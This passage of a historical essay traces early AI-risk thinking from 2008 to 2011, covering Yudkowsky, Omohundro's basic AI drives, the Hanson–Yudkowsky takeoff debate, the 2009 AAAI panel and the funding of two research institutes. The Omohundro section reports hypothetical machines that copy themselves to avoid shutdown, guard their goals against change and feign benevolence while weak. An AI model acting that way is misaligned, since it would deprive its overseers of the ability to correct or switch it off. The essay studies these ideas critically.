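In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of chapters by specialists on dangers such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Many of these specialists met at a conference at Oxford the same year, where Yudkowsky also spoke. In an informal survey of the participants, the median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the same for weapons made with nanotechnology. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are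 probably more worried than other experts, but even they saw AI as one danger of several.

### Researchers who wanted to build general AI

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom studied the risks, a few AI researchers were trying to revive the field's original aim of building machines with general intelligence. They regretted the field's turn to narrow techniques and called their own subject artificial general intelligence (AGI) to distinguish it. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and entrepreneur, did the most to organise them. They held a workshop near Washington in 2006, and a book of papers called *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a chapter by Yudkowsky, came out in 2007. Their first full conference took place in Memphis in 2008, and more followed.

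The two groups overlapped. Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, and in 2007 he became the Singularity Institute's director of research. The next year the institute supported the launch of OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, even though it had come to fear such machines. Its support fitted Legg's view that safety research needed a real design to work on, but was hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that nobody should build the machine before solving friendliness. Goertzel later became one of the institute's critics.

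Another group asked how to make ordinary machines behave ethically. In *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press, late 2008), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen argued that computers were already making decisions with moral consequences unsupervised. They described two ways to build an ethical machine. In the top-down approach, the designer programs in a moral theory, such as a rule to maximise happiness or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. But such rules conflict, and no computer could work out every consequence of every action. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from experience, roughly as a child does, but the designer can't easily check what it has learned. Wallach and Allen expected useful systems to need both.

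Wallach and Allen's readers and Yudkowsky's seldom read each other's work. Wallach and Allen were mainly concerned with machines with limited abilities that would be in use within years and that an engineer could correct after a mistake. Yudkowsky was concerned with a machine that could rewrite itself and might resist correction. But both had to decide where a machine's values should come from. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It was more a design philosophy than a plan, and as Burden et al. point out, it left open how much people would have to agree before the machine could act.

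### Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk

The Singularity Institute's fullest statement of its case in these years was a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2006) opens the draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He argued that AI researchers had embarrassed themselves with broken promises because people easily think they know more about intelligence than they do. Making a star out of hydrogen is also very hard, he observed, but astronomers have no reputation for failure because they never promised to make one. He saw this overconfidence about intelligence as a reason to distrust confident claims that AI would be safe, as well as those that it was near.

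One mistake is to assume that a machine will have human motives. People have only met the minds of humans and related animals, which evolved for similar purposes. Engineers could build a far wider range of minds. A machine could therefore be dangerous through indifference to people, without hating them.

Yudkowsky also thought that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They put a dull person at one end and Einstein at the other, although the two would be close together on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. A machine might spend years below the human range, looking stupid to everyone, and then cross it quickly. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. For weeks the team stacked uranium and graphite without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. Once each splitting atom caused an average of just 1.0006 others to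 split, the reaction grew exponentially. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might likewise improve little until each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

The comparison with Fermi's reactor shows that smooth progress can have a sudden result, but not that AI has a similar threshold. Fermi knew the physics, had control rods ready, and measured how close the reactor was to the critical point, where each fission causes on average one more. Nobody in 2008 knew how to measure how many further improvements each improvement to an AI would lead to, or whether that number would stay above one as the easy improvements ran out.

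The chapter then distinguished two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, the designers build what they intended, but it turns out to be bad for people. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't do what they intended. Yudkowsky illustrated the second with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked on the test pictures but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He later admitted that the story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report of it.

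He applied the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training machines to value human happiness as shown by smiles and other expressions. Yudkowsky warned that a powerful machine trained on pictures of smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network did not hold for machines that learn from reward, and that he had replaced the proposal in 2004. The general problem remains despite this objection, because a machine can satisfy every test its designers thought of and still pursue something they did not want.

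Yudkowsky distrusted any plan that required every country or every researcher to hold back, because a single exception would defeat it. He preferred a plan that one group could carry out alone, which in practice meant building a friendly AI before anyone built another kind. This plan depended on his belief that the first project to succeed would be far ahead of the others.

### Omohundro's basic AI drives

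The chapter did not explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would do anything drastic. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the best-known answer, which he presented at the Singularity Summit in 2007 and published as "The Basic AI Drives" in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008. He asked what a machine that chooses actions by their expected results would do if its designers gave it a goal and no other instructions. His example was a robot whose only goal was to play good chess.

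Suppose that the robot expects to achieve an amount *V* of its goal if it keeps running and nothing if someone switches it off. The chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot could take some precaution, such as copying itself to another computer, that lowers the chance to *q* but costs an amount *c* of the goal in time and effort. The precaution pays whenever

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

If *V* stands for chess games, the robot protects itself because it can't play chess when it is off. *V* could equally stand for something else, and nothing in the calculation represents fear of death or a wish to live.

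The same reasoning yields the other drives. More computers, energy and money help with nearly any goal, as does better programming, so the machine has reason to acquire resources and improve itself. It will also tend to keep its present goal, because a future version that wanted something else would play less chess. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explained this with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die. A friendly machine would protect its goal for the same reason, but so would a machine whose goal was slightly wrong. Such a machine might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, since its makers would otherwise destroy it.

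Bostrom had already described an extreme case, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips or factories, and would stop people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden et al. describe a further problem with trying to repair the goal. If the machine must make exactly a million paperclips and then stop, it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may consume the planet to keep checking.

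Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it, so he was not claiming that every AI would behave in these ways. The strength of the argument also depends on how closely a machine resembles a maximiser of expected value. A weak chess program has the same goal as Omohundro's robot but contains no model of its own power switch, so it can't plan to stop people from turning it off. A machine that aims only for a good enough result, or that considers only a few permitted actions, may have little reason to take over anything.

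A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, writing as Roko, pressed this objection in 2008. He imagined a universe with two states, A and B, and a program that switches endlessly between them. The program doesn't seem to maximise anything, but another reader answered that it maximises the number of switches. Roko replied that if a goal can be any pattern over a whole history, everything counts as a maximiser, because one can always invent a goal that fits what a thing did. He was right that the label predicts nothing when used so loosely. Omohundro's conclusion needs the stronger claim that advanced machines will look ahead and choose among many actions to achieve some fairly simple result. Burden et al. add that humans are intelligent without obviously behaving like this, so high intelligence may not require it.

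### Could one project pull ahead of the world?

Omohundro's drives would matter much less if every AI had equally capable rivals and people could correct mistakes as they appeared. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could suddenly leave the others behind. They wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in reasoning that had begun in November 2006 with FHI's support. Hanson taught at George Mason University and was an FHI research associate. He had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before taking up economics.

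Hanson thought machines could transform the world quickly. He expected whole brain emulations to come before AI designed from scratch, and thought that cheap copies of skilled workers would make the economy grow very fast. He based his projection on past growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

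But no small group took over the world in either of those transitions. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained a lead, and then others copied them, bought from them or traded with them. Hanson argued that most progress consists of many small innovations by many people, so any one team makes only a tiny share of the improvements it depends on. He imagined a company that claimed its tools improved one another so well that it would soon outgrow the rest of the economy. An investor would be right to doubt the claim, since other firms could sell better versions of most of those tools. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried something like this in the 1960s, building computer tools to help his team build better tools, but his laboratory didn't take over the world, even though his ideas spread around it.

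Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern. He thought a capable mind needs a huge stock of detailed knowledge more than it needs one brilliant design. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand. He thought AI projects could buy or copy such knowledge from one another, and would specialise as firms do. A project that kept everything secret to stay ahead would lose the benefit of everyone else's work.

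Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never improved the brains of the people using them, which mattered most. Brains had also stayed much the same throughout Hanson's history of growth, from farmers to engineers. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would change the one part of the process that had stayed fixed, so past growth rates gave little guide to what would follow. He used human evolution as evidence. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, yet the gap in technology is far greater. He inferred that a few changes to the design of a mind can have enormous effects, and that a project could find such changes before its rivals.

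He also argued that self-improvement was unlikely to proceed at a speed comfortable for people. Either each improvement would make the next one easier, and the process would explode, or it would soon run down. Only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would produce steady growth on a human timescale. An equation helps to test this. Let *I* be the machine's ability and suppose that it improves at the rate

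d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵃ.

If *a* is greater than 1, *I* becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, it would grow until some other limit stopped it. If *a* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *a* lies between 0 and 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The process therefore neither explodes nor stops for a wide range of values. Even when growth is exponential, ability may take minutes or decades to double, depending on the constant *k*. Yudkowsky's conclusion could still be correct, but only for particular values of *a* and *k*, which neither man could measure.

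Hanson explained the evidence from evolution differently. He thought early humans pulled ahead because they could share what they learned and build up knowledge over generations. Other species could not copy this ability because they could not borrow human genes, whereas firms and laboratories do copy one another. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs with different designs might be unable to exchange their most important improvements, much as giving a chimpanzee part of a human brain would not improve it.

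They also disagreed about what kind of reasoning to trust. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested on many past cases, and he complained that Yudkowsky had invented new ones for a single future event. Yudkowsky thought past cases were a poor guide when the cause of growth was about to change, and that a rough causal argument could then do better. On the evidence available in 2008, Hanson had better support for his claim that innovations usually spread, because he could point to many cases. Yudkowsky had a plausible reason to expect an exception, but no example of a machine that had improved itself for long. The debate ended without agreement, and they held another in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York.

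### From *Overcoming Bias* to *LessWrong*

The debate was a small part of what Yudkowsky wrote for the blog. For about two years he posted almost daily on probability, cognitive biases, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI, in essays that readers came to call the Sequences. His interest in biases came from his view of AI. He thought the first superintelligence might be the last chance to get the problem right, so people couldn't learn by trial and error and would have to reach the correct answer by argument alone. He wanted to find and train people who could notice when their own reasoning had gone wrong, as his had before 2002.

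In February 2009 Yudkowsky started *LessWrong*, a site where anyone could post and readers could vote on what others wrote. Its first material was his old essays, and *Overcoming Bias* later became Hanson's personal blog. Many people who came to *LessWrong* for advice on clear thinking first met the argument about AI there. The same year, the Singularity Institute began a Visiting Fellows programme, which brought people to the Bay Area for several weeks of joint work. Many of them had discovered the institute through *LessWrong*.

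## The 2009 panel of leading AI researchers on long-term AI futures

In February 2009, the month Yudkowsky started *LessWrong*, a group of leading AI researchers spent a weekend on the California coast discussing, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, convened the group as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Their short public report is the best record of what eminent AI researchers thought about the intelligence explosion around 2010. Most of them doubted it was coming, and they suggested scientists should tell the public so.

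### Horvitz's panel

Horvitz set up the study in 2008, partly in response to public anxiety. He told the New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he felt the society would sooner or later have to make a statement because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and people's worries about intelligent machines. He added that technologists were replacing religion, and that some of their ideas resembled the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. Horvitz also knew the older literature. John Markoff, who wrote the article, said he had learned of Good's argument by interviewing Horvitz, according to the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009). Good died that April, six weeks after the panel met.

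AAAI published the panel's broad terms of reference on its website. Horvitz asked the members to consider when AI might succeed, including the prospect that machines would surpass human intelligence "in a variety of ways". He also asked them to respond to concerns about loss of human control and to think about what people could do in advance. The terms cited Good and Vinge, mentioned popular films and Asimov's laws for robots, and promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

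The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Andrew Ng of Stanford, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car Stanley won a desert race in 2005. The *New Scientist* article *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009) described the panel as a mixture of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars, but nearly all the members were AI researchers.

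The panelists divided into three groups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the group on the pace of AI, public concerns about it and the control of intelligent machines. The group on potentially disruptive advances, led by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, ended up dealing with shorter-term problems. David Waltz of Columbia University led the group on ethics and law. Between 1971 and 1992, he was one of the few researchers to publish a forecast of something like human-level AI.

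The members talked by phone and email for several months before meeting in private at the Asilomar conference centre. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February, a weekend. The New York Times gave 25 February, a Wednesday, but Campbell also described a weekend meeting, so AAAI's date is probably right. AAAI's caption to the group photograph names 19 people. It omits Etzioni and five other members, who may have taken part only remotely.

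### What the members told colleagues and reporters

The panel first presented its findings on 15 July 2009 in a one-hour session at a large AI conference in Pasadena. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists six speakers besides the two chairs, including Dietterich, Mitchell, Tambe and Waltz.

Campbell's account of the findings contains two facts that the written report omits. The members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. Campbell also said that most of them thought an intelligence explosion unlikely in the foreseeable future because no current project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Dietterich pointed out that much AI research didn't aim at general intelligence, and produced "idiot-savants" that were good at one narrow task.

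This argument is reasonable for the near future, but it doesn't address what would happen once somebody built a human-level machine. Someone who expected such a machine in 20 years expected it by 2029, within the careers of many researchers then at work. The panel accepted that human-level AI was possible but disagreed widely about when it would come. It also doubted that rapid self-improvement or a large-scale loss of control would follow, and only these doubts became well known.

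Panel members were more worried about crime. They imagined a smartphone virus that would read the owner's messages, listen to their calls, and then impersonate the owner with little help from the thieves who planted it. Most of the researchers thought they could write such a program themselves. "If we could do it, they could," said Mitchell, referring to organised criminals. Horvitz warned that people were close to building systems too complex and opaque for anyone to understand.

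The New York Times put the story on its front page, under a headline that was more alarming than the article. According to Markoff, the researchers agreed that a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off, and they "generally discounted" the idea of highly centralised superintelligences. Mitchell had arrived optimistic about AI and convinced that both Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer entrepreneur who feared the new technologies, were far off in their predictions. Markoff reported that the meeting changed Mitchell's thinking, but the only change Mitchell described was that he now wanted to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and governments collect.

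### The interim report

In August the two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published a summary of a few pages, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They associated the hope of utopia with Kurzweil and the fear of catastrophe with popular novels and films about robots. They thought the public and the futurists dwelt on these extremes and overlooked AI's ordinary benefits and problems.

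McAllester's group suggested that researchers reach out to people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It also suggested that they explain why scientists felt comfortable, describe how AI could improve people's lives, and direct attention to shorter-term problems that someone could act on.

The members also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, so that it would surprise its users less often. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. Horvitz and Selman expected such work to clarify how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

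That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could judge its likelihood, they had little basis for assuring the public that it was unlikely. The panel could have replied that scientists may ignore a vague claim until somebody makes it precise, but then it should have told the public that nobody had yet made the case properly, which is a weaker statement than calling the outcome improbable.

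Bill Hibbard, whose plan to train machines on human smiles Yudkowsky had attacked, objected to the reassurance for a different reason. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He allowed that people might not have to fear losing control of the machines, but he feared what their owners would do, since the machines would serve some people and not others. The machines could put most workers out of a job or give a dictator an army of robots that nobody could resist. If people's intelligence came to depend on how large an artificial brain they could afford, the poor would be unable to catch up.

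Most of the interim report deals with less dramatic matters. Tambe's group asked for more work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on passing control smoothly between people and machines. Its members knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI methods in malicious software, but they wanted researchers to prepare defences before anyone did. Waltz's group discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, and how people would react to machines that seemed to have feelings. Horvitz had recently built such a program, which asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that.

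Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its history. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique for moving genes between organisms. They had already halted some experiments, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work could resume. Horvitz and Selman shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility but saw few other similarities. The biologists had faced a sudden advance that demanded urgent decisions, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, given the hopes people had held over the years. Some panel members thought that only non-experts felt any urgency, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples.

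### The missing argument

The interim report contains no argument for the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. It gives no probabilities, no dates and no count of the members who disagreed. Readers couldn't tell whether "low likelihood" meant one chance in ten or one in a million. The difference matters enormously for a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, because a one-in-ten risk would justify a large research programme even if nine out of ten experts expected no trouble.

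A fuller report should have supplied what was missing. In July 2009 the New York Times reported that it was expected by the end of the year. Three years later, Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted their summary in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* and still described the final report as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel had the interim report and the slides from the Pasadena session, but no final report. The panel most likely never published one.

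The book includes two replies to the summary. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the summary reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might still come fairly soon, perhaps from ideas about the brain, and gave the example of "deep machine learning", which uses layers of processing somewhat like those of the cortex. He warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose reply was much milder, agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important. He thought this, along with continued discussion, was the best way to secure a good outcome.

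### McAllester's answer and Horvitz's mixed feelings

McAllester chaired the group that wanted to reassure the public, but in July 2009 he told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers could surpass human thought in the next couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Fortnow described the conversation in *The Singularity*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. McAllester wouldn't commit himself to a date. He expected people to notice first that they could converse easily with computers, starting with better automated help lines. The "AI Chain Reaction", his name for Good's intelligence explosion, would come later. Fortnow disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways no computer can.

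In 2010 or 2011, a reader of the interim report emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been progress in sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort. His reply, as the reader published it, contained no rationale. McAllester wrote that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought a chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed" and that he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen".

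McAllester later wrote on his blog that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when success would come, and therefore prudent to consider how to make AI friendly. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 list of prominent researchers who took the subject seriously, quotes him at length. McAllester expected early general AI to be safe, and thought researchers could use it to test methods of control before later systems became dangerous. Yudkowsky wanted those methods to be ready before anyone built general AI.

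Horvitz also sounded less sure in a radio interview than in the report he signed. He said that thinking an automated receptionist like the one he was building might lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747. But when the interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no and admitted to "mixed feelings".

By 2014 Horvitz was treating loss of control of AI as an open question. That year he persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI that would publish an assessment every five years for a century, an idea that grew out of the panel. His memo on the study's aims, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed loss of control among 18 possible topics. He asked whether it was possible, how it might come about and what research could make it less likely. He thought studies might either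 show that the fears were baseless or suggest precautions. But he expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI into hospitals, schools and cars to keep outweighing the concerns about AI, and he worried that premature fear might slow valuable research.

Horvitz's later summary of the panel differs from the one he published in 2009. The interim report described overall scepticism, but his slides for a talk on the Stanford study listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's findings (Horvitz, 2016). He also said that the panel had discussed containment and the need to be ready for a jump in the abilities of machine learning, neither of which appears in the interim report. Seven years of rapid progress may have affected his memory, but he had told the New York Times in 2009 that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory. The panel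 therefore probably did discuss containment, and the chairs left it out of their summary.

### What the panel is evidence for

The panel is good evidence that only a minority of leading AI researchers worried about an intelligence explosion. Its members were eminent, they had months to think, and their terms of reference required them to consider the subject. By contrast, many of the experts who dismissed the idea elsewhere were answering a reporter's question on the spot.

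The summary is weaker evidence of how strongly the panel's members held that view, or how many of them did. Horvitz and Selman wrote it and published no vote. It does not show that McAllester, who chaired the group behind the advice on outreach, took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. The panel was also not a random sample of the field. Its members had all built successful careers in the AI of the time, and none came from Goertzel's circle of AGI researchers. The society also had a reason to calm the public. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage people before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food.

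The chairs framed the subject in a way that made it easier to dismiss. They contrasted the panel's expertise with film plots and Kurzweil's prophecies. The members also discussed whether the internet might become self-aware, and thought this would not happen soon. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from a later talk about how opinion had since changed, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist.

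The panel doesn't appear to have consulted the people who had thought longest about the danger. Its list of members includes nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from their field of machine ethics had attended either. The members reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but Horvitz and Selman don't mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom, or discuss Omohundro's argument, published the year before, that a machine with a harmless goal would have reason to resist being switched off. Readers therefore can't tell whether the members had found a flaw in that argument or had never read it.

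## How many people worked on the problem in 2010, and on what budget

In 2010, the people worldwide who were paid to work on the risk from machines more intelligent than humans probably numbered fewer than the 25 members of Horvitz's panel. A strict count gives about six and a generous one about twenty. Most were at the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Each institute ran on less than a million dollars a year, and FHI put most of its effort into other subjects.

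### The Singularity Institute's payroll

The clearest record of the Singularity Institute's staff is an interview from February 2011. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jasen Murray and others at the institute what each person did and what the work cost. Four people had full-time salaries, which totaled about $226,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000.

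Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received room, board and $1,500 a month. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about whether the other fellows also got the $1,500 or only room and board. Salaries and fellows together cost about $406,000 a year. The institute put its total spending at around $500,000 a year, which left roughly $94,000 for travel, conferences and other expenses.

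The institute reported larger sums in its tax filings, which show revenue of $914,898 and spending of $644,669 in 2010 (ProPublica, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*). The Singularity Summit probably explains most of the difference in spending. The institute earned $158,891 from its programmes that year, presumably almost all of it from the Summit, and its staff told Karnofsky that the event slightly more than paid for itself. If the Summit cost about as much as it earned, everything else cost around $486,000, which fits the estimate in the interview. Total spending rose to $955,744 in 2011.

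### A handful of donors

A *LessWrong* reader considering a donation went through the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). A few rich people supplied most of the income, though the reader had expected many small donations from enthusiasts. In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000.

Thiel was still the largest donor in 2010. The institute told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year. If all of it arrived in 2010, he provided about a third of that year's $756,002 in donations. The institute ended the year with net assets of $439,831, enough for about eight months at its 2010 rate of spending. If Thiel had stopped giving, it could have continued for a while, but it would have had to shrink.

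Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built the internet telephone service Skype, was a newer donor. He had spent several days travelling around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas. He found nobody, and started giving the institute money.

The institute's financial controls were weak. It reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, almost a fifth of the $631,794 it received that year, and said it was taking legal action to recover the money. The 2009 filing listed Yudkowsky's pay as $95,000, but he said the payroll company had mistakenly included his January 2010 salary. The reader who studied the filings thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer, and advised the institute to move to "a cheaper part of the planet".

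### The house in Santa Clara

In the summer of 2009, 15 *LessWrong* readers shared a house in Santa Clara while working on the institute's projects. That December, Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) invited others to join at any time of year. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), an advertisement for the next summer, describes the visitors as volunteers who stayed for between one week and three months while the institute paid for their flights, food and rooms.

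Many of these people had other careers. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of his holiday in the house. In a comment on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, he recalled working on the website for the Singularity Summit and on the Uncertain Future, an online tool that turned a visitor's estimates into a probability that AI would arrive by a given date. Mike Blume, a doctoral student in particle physics, first came in the summer of 2009 and stayed much longer than most. xuenay describes him in *Travel diary, days 38-47* as looking after the institute's computers while interning at the start-up of Rolf Nelson, a co-author of some of the institute's papers.

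By the end of 2010, the institute's website listed 27 Visiting Fellows, who were graduates or students of universities including Harvard, Cambridge and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Around then, the group moved from Santa Clara to Berkeley.

The programme in that form was due to end in March 2011. Its successor, a "Rationality Boot Camp", was to teach clear thinking from June to mid-August.

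### What the Singularity Institute's staff did

Early in 2011 the institute's two best-paid people, Vassar and Yudkowsky, were working mainly on subjects other than AI. Vassar wanted to set up a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on popular but confusing topics such as nutrition. He hoped this would be useful in itself and would show that some people are better than others at working out what is true. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Since February 2010 he had also been publishing a long Harry Potter fan fiction, which brought many new readers to his ideas. A supporter pointed out on *LessWrong* that he was working on his book, not "busy writing his Harry Potter fanfic".

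This was less of a diversion than it looks, because Yudkowsky thought that people had to reason much better before anyone could solve the problem of friendly AI. But the four full-time salaries did not pay for four people to work on AI risk. Willey ran the office, and Salamon was the only other salaried researcher. She and Carl Shulman, who had joined through the fellows' programme, spent their time turning the group's ideas into papers that academics might publish. De Blanc and Rayhawk had been surveying the literature on AGI, and were now preparing work for that year's AGI conference, which Google was hosting. The fellows were trying to model friendliness mathematically and studying why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations, which may bear on humanity's own chances of survival.

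The central technical problem was how a machine could keep rewriting its own program without changing its overall goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that makes a million changes to its code, one after another, and can't afford a single catastrophic mistake. Suppose that each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal. The chance that the goal survives all of them is

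(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Ordinary testing could hardly show that a change was safer than that, so the institute hoped for mathematical proof. The closest thing to a model was the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after it proves that the new version will do better. It worked only in theory and under strong assumptions. Fellows were also revising "updateless" decision theory, in which a machine acts on the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

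De Blanc's main paper was about a difficulty with machines that maximise expected value. To evaluate an option, such a machine multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose it considers an endless series of hypotheses, each half as likely as the one before but with an outcome worth three times as much. Each hypothesis then adds 1.5 times as much to the total as the last, and the total grows without limit. De Blanc showed that, under certain assumptions, a machine with no upper limit on the value it can assign to an outcome has this problem with every option, and can't rank them because their expected values are all undefined. The result applies to an idealised machine that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, so it has little bearing on any program that existed in 2010.

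Other papers dealt with forecasting and policy. Rayhawk, Salamon and three co-authors argued in 2009 that people should assign probabilities to a wide range of outcomes instead of telling stories about the future of AI. Shulman wrote about arms control, worried that countries or companies might race to build advanced AI and that the winner would be whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed. He and the other fellows presented several of these papers at conferences on computing and philosophy, where few AI researchers would have heard them.

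The institute also held back some work. It told Karnofsky that publishing results useful for building AGI could be dangerous, because its mission was to make sure friendly AI came before any other kind. It was still trying to lay the groundwork for a friendly AI and did not claim to be building one yet. It thought a real project might one day cost several million dollars a year. In their 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted the institute was "too small to carry out all the needed research". They hoped to prompt research elsewhere on stable goals, brain emulation, models of AI risk, and how institutions could make better decisions.

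Academics had barely noticed any of this. The *LessWrong* post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* found 15 papers from those three years on the institute's website, and Google Scholar showed only one citation across all 15. The papers were too recent for this to prove much, and the post's author thought that the Sequences, at about a million words, might have more influence than everything else the two institutes had published.

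### How much of FHI's work was about AI

Sandberg recalls that FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. But for half of the two years covered by FHI's report on 2008 to 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were the entire research staff. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, one of the three, was on maternity leave for a year, and Eric Mandelbaum, whom FHI had chosen from more than 170 applicants, had been there for only two months at the time of the report.

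FHI also had research associates, including Hanson, but it didn't pay them. George Mason University paid Hanson's salary, and an Oxford college paid the philosopher Toby Ord's. Some of the people FHI did pay worked on unrelated subjects. One of Mandelbaum's papers was about a puzzle that interested John Locke, whether a man born blind who gained his sight could recognise by eye a shape he knew by touch.

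Between October 2008 and September 2009, FHI received £230,987 in donations, 70% of it from one unnamed philanthropist. FHI said donations made up about half its budget and the James Martin School provided the rest, which implies a total of around £462,000 ($711,000). That is more than the Singularity Institute received in 2009. The School's direct funding of FHI ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

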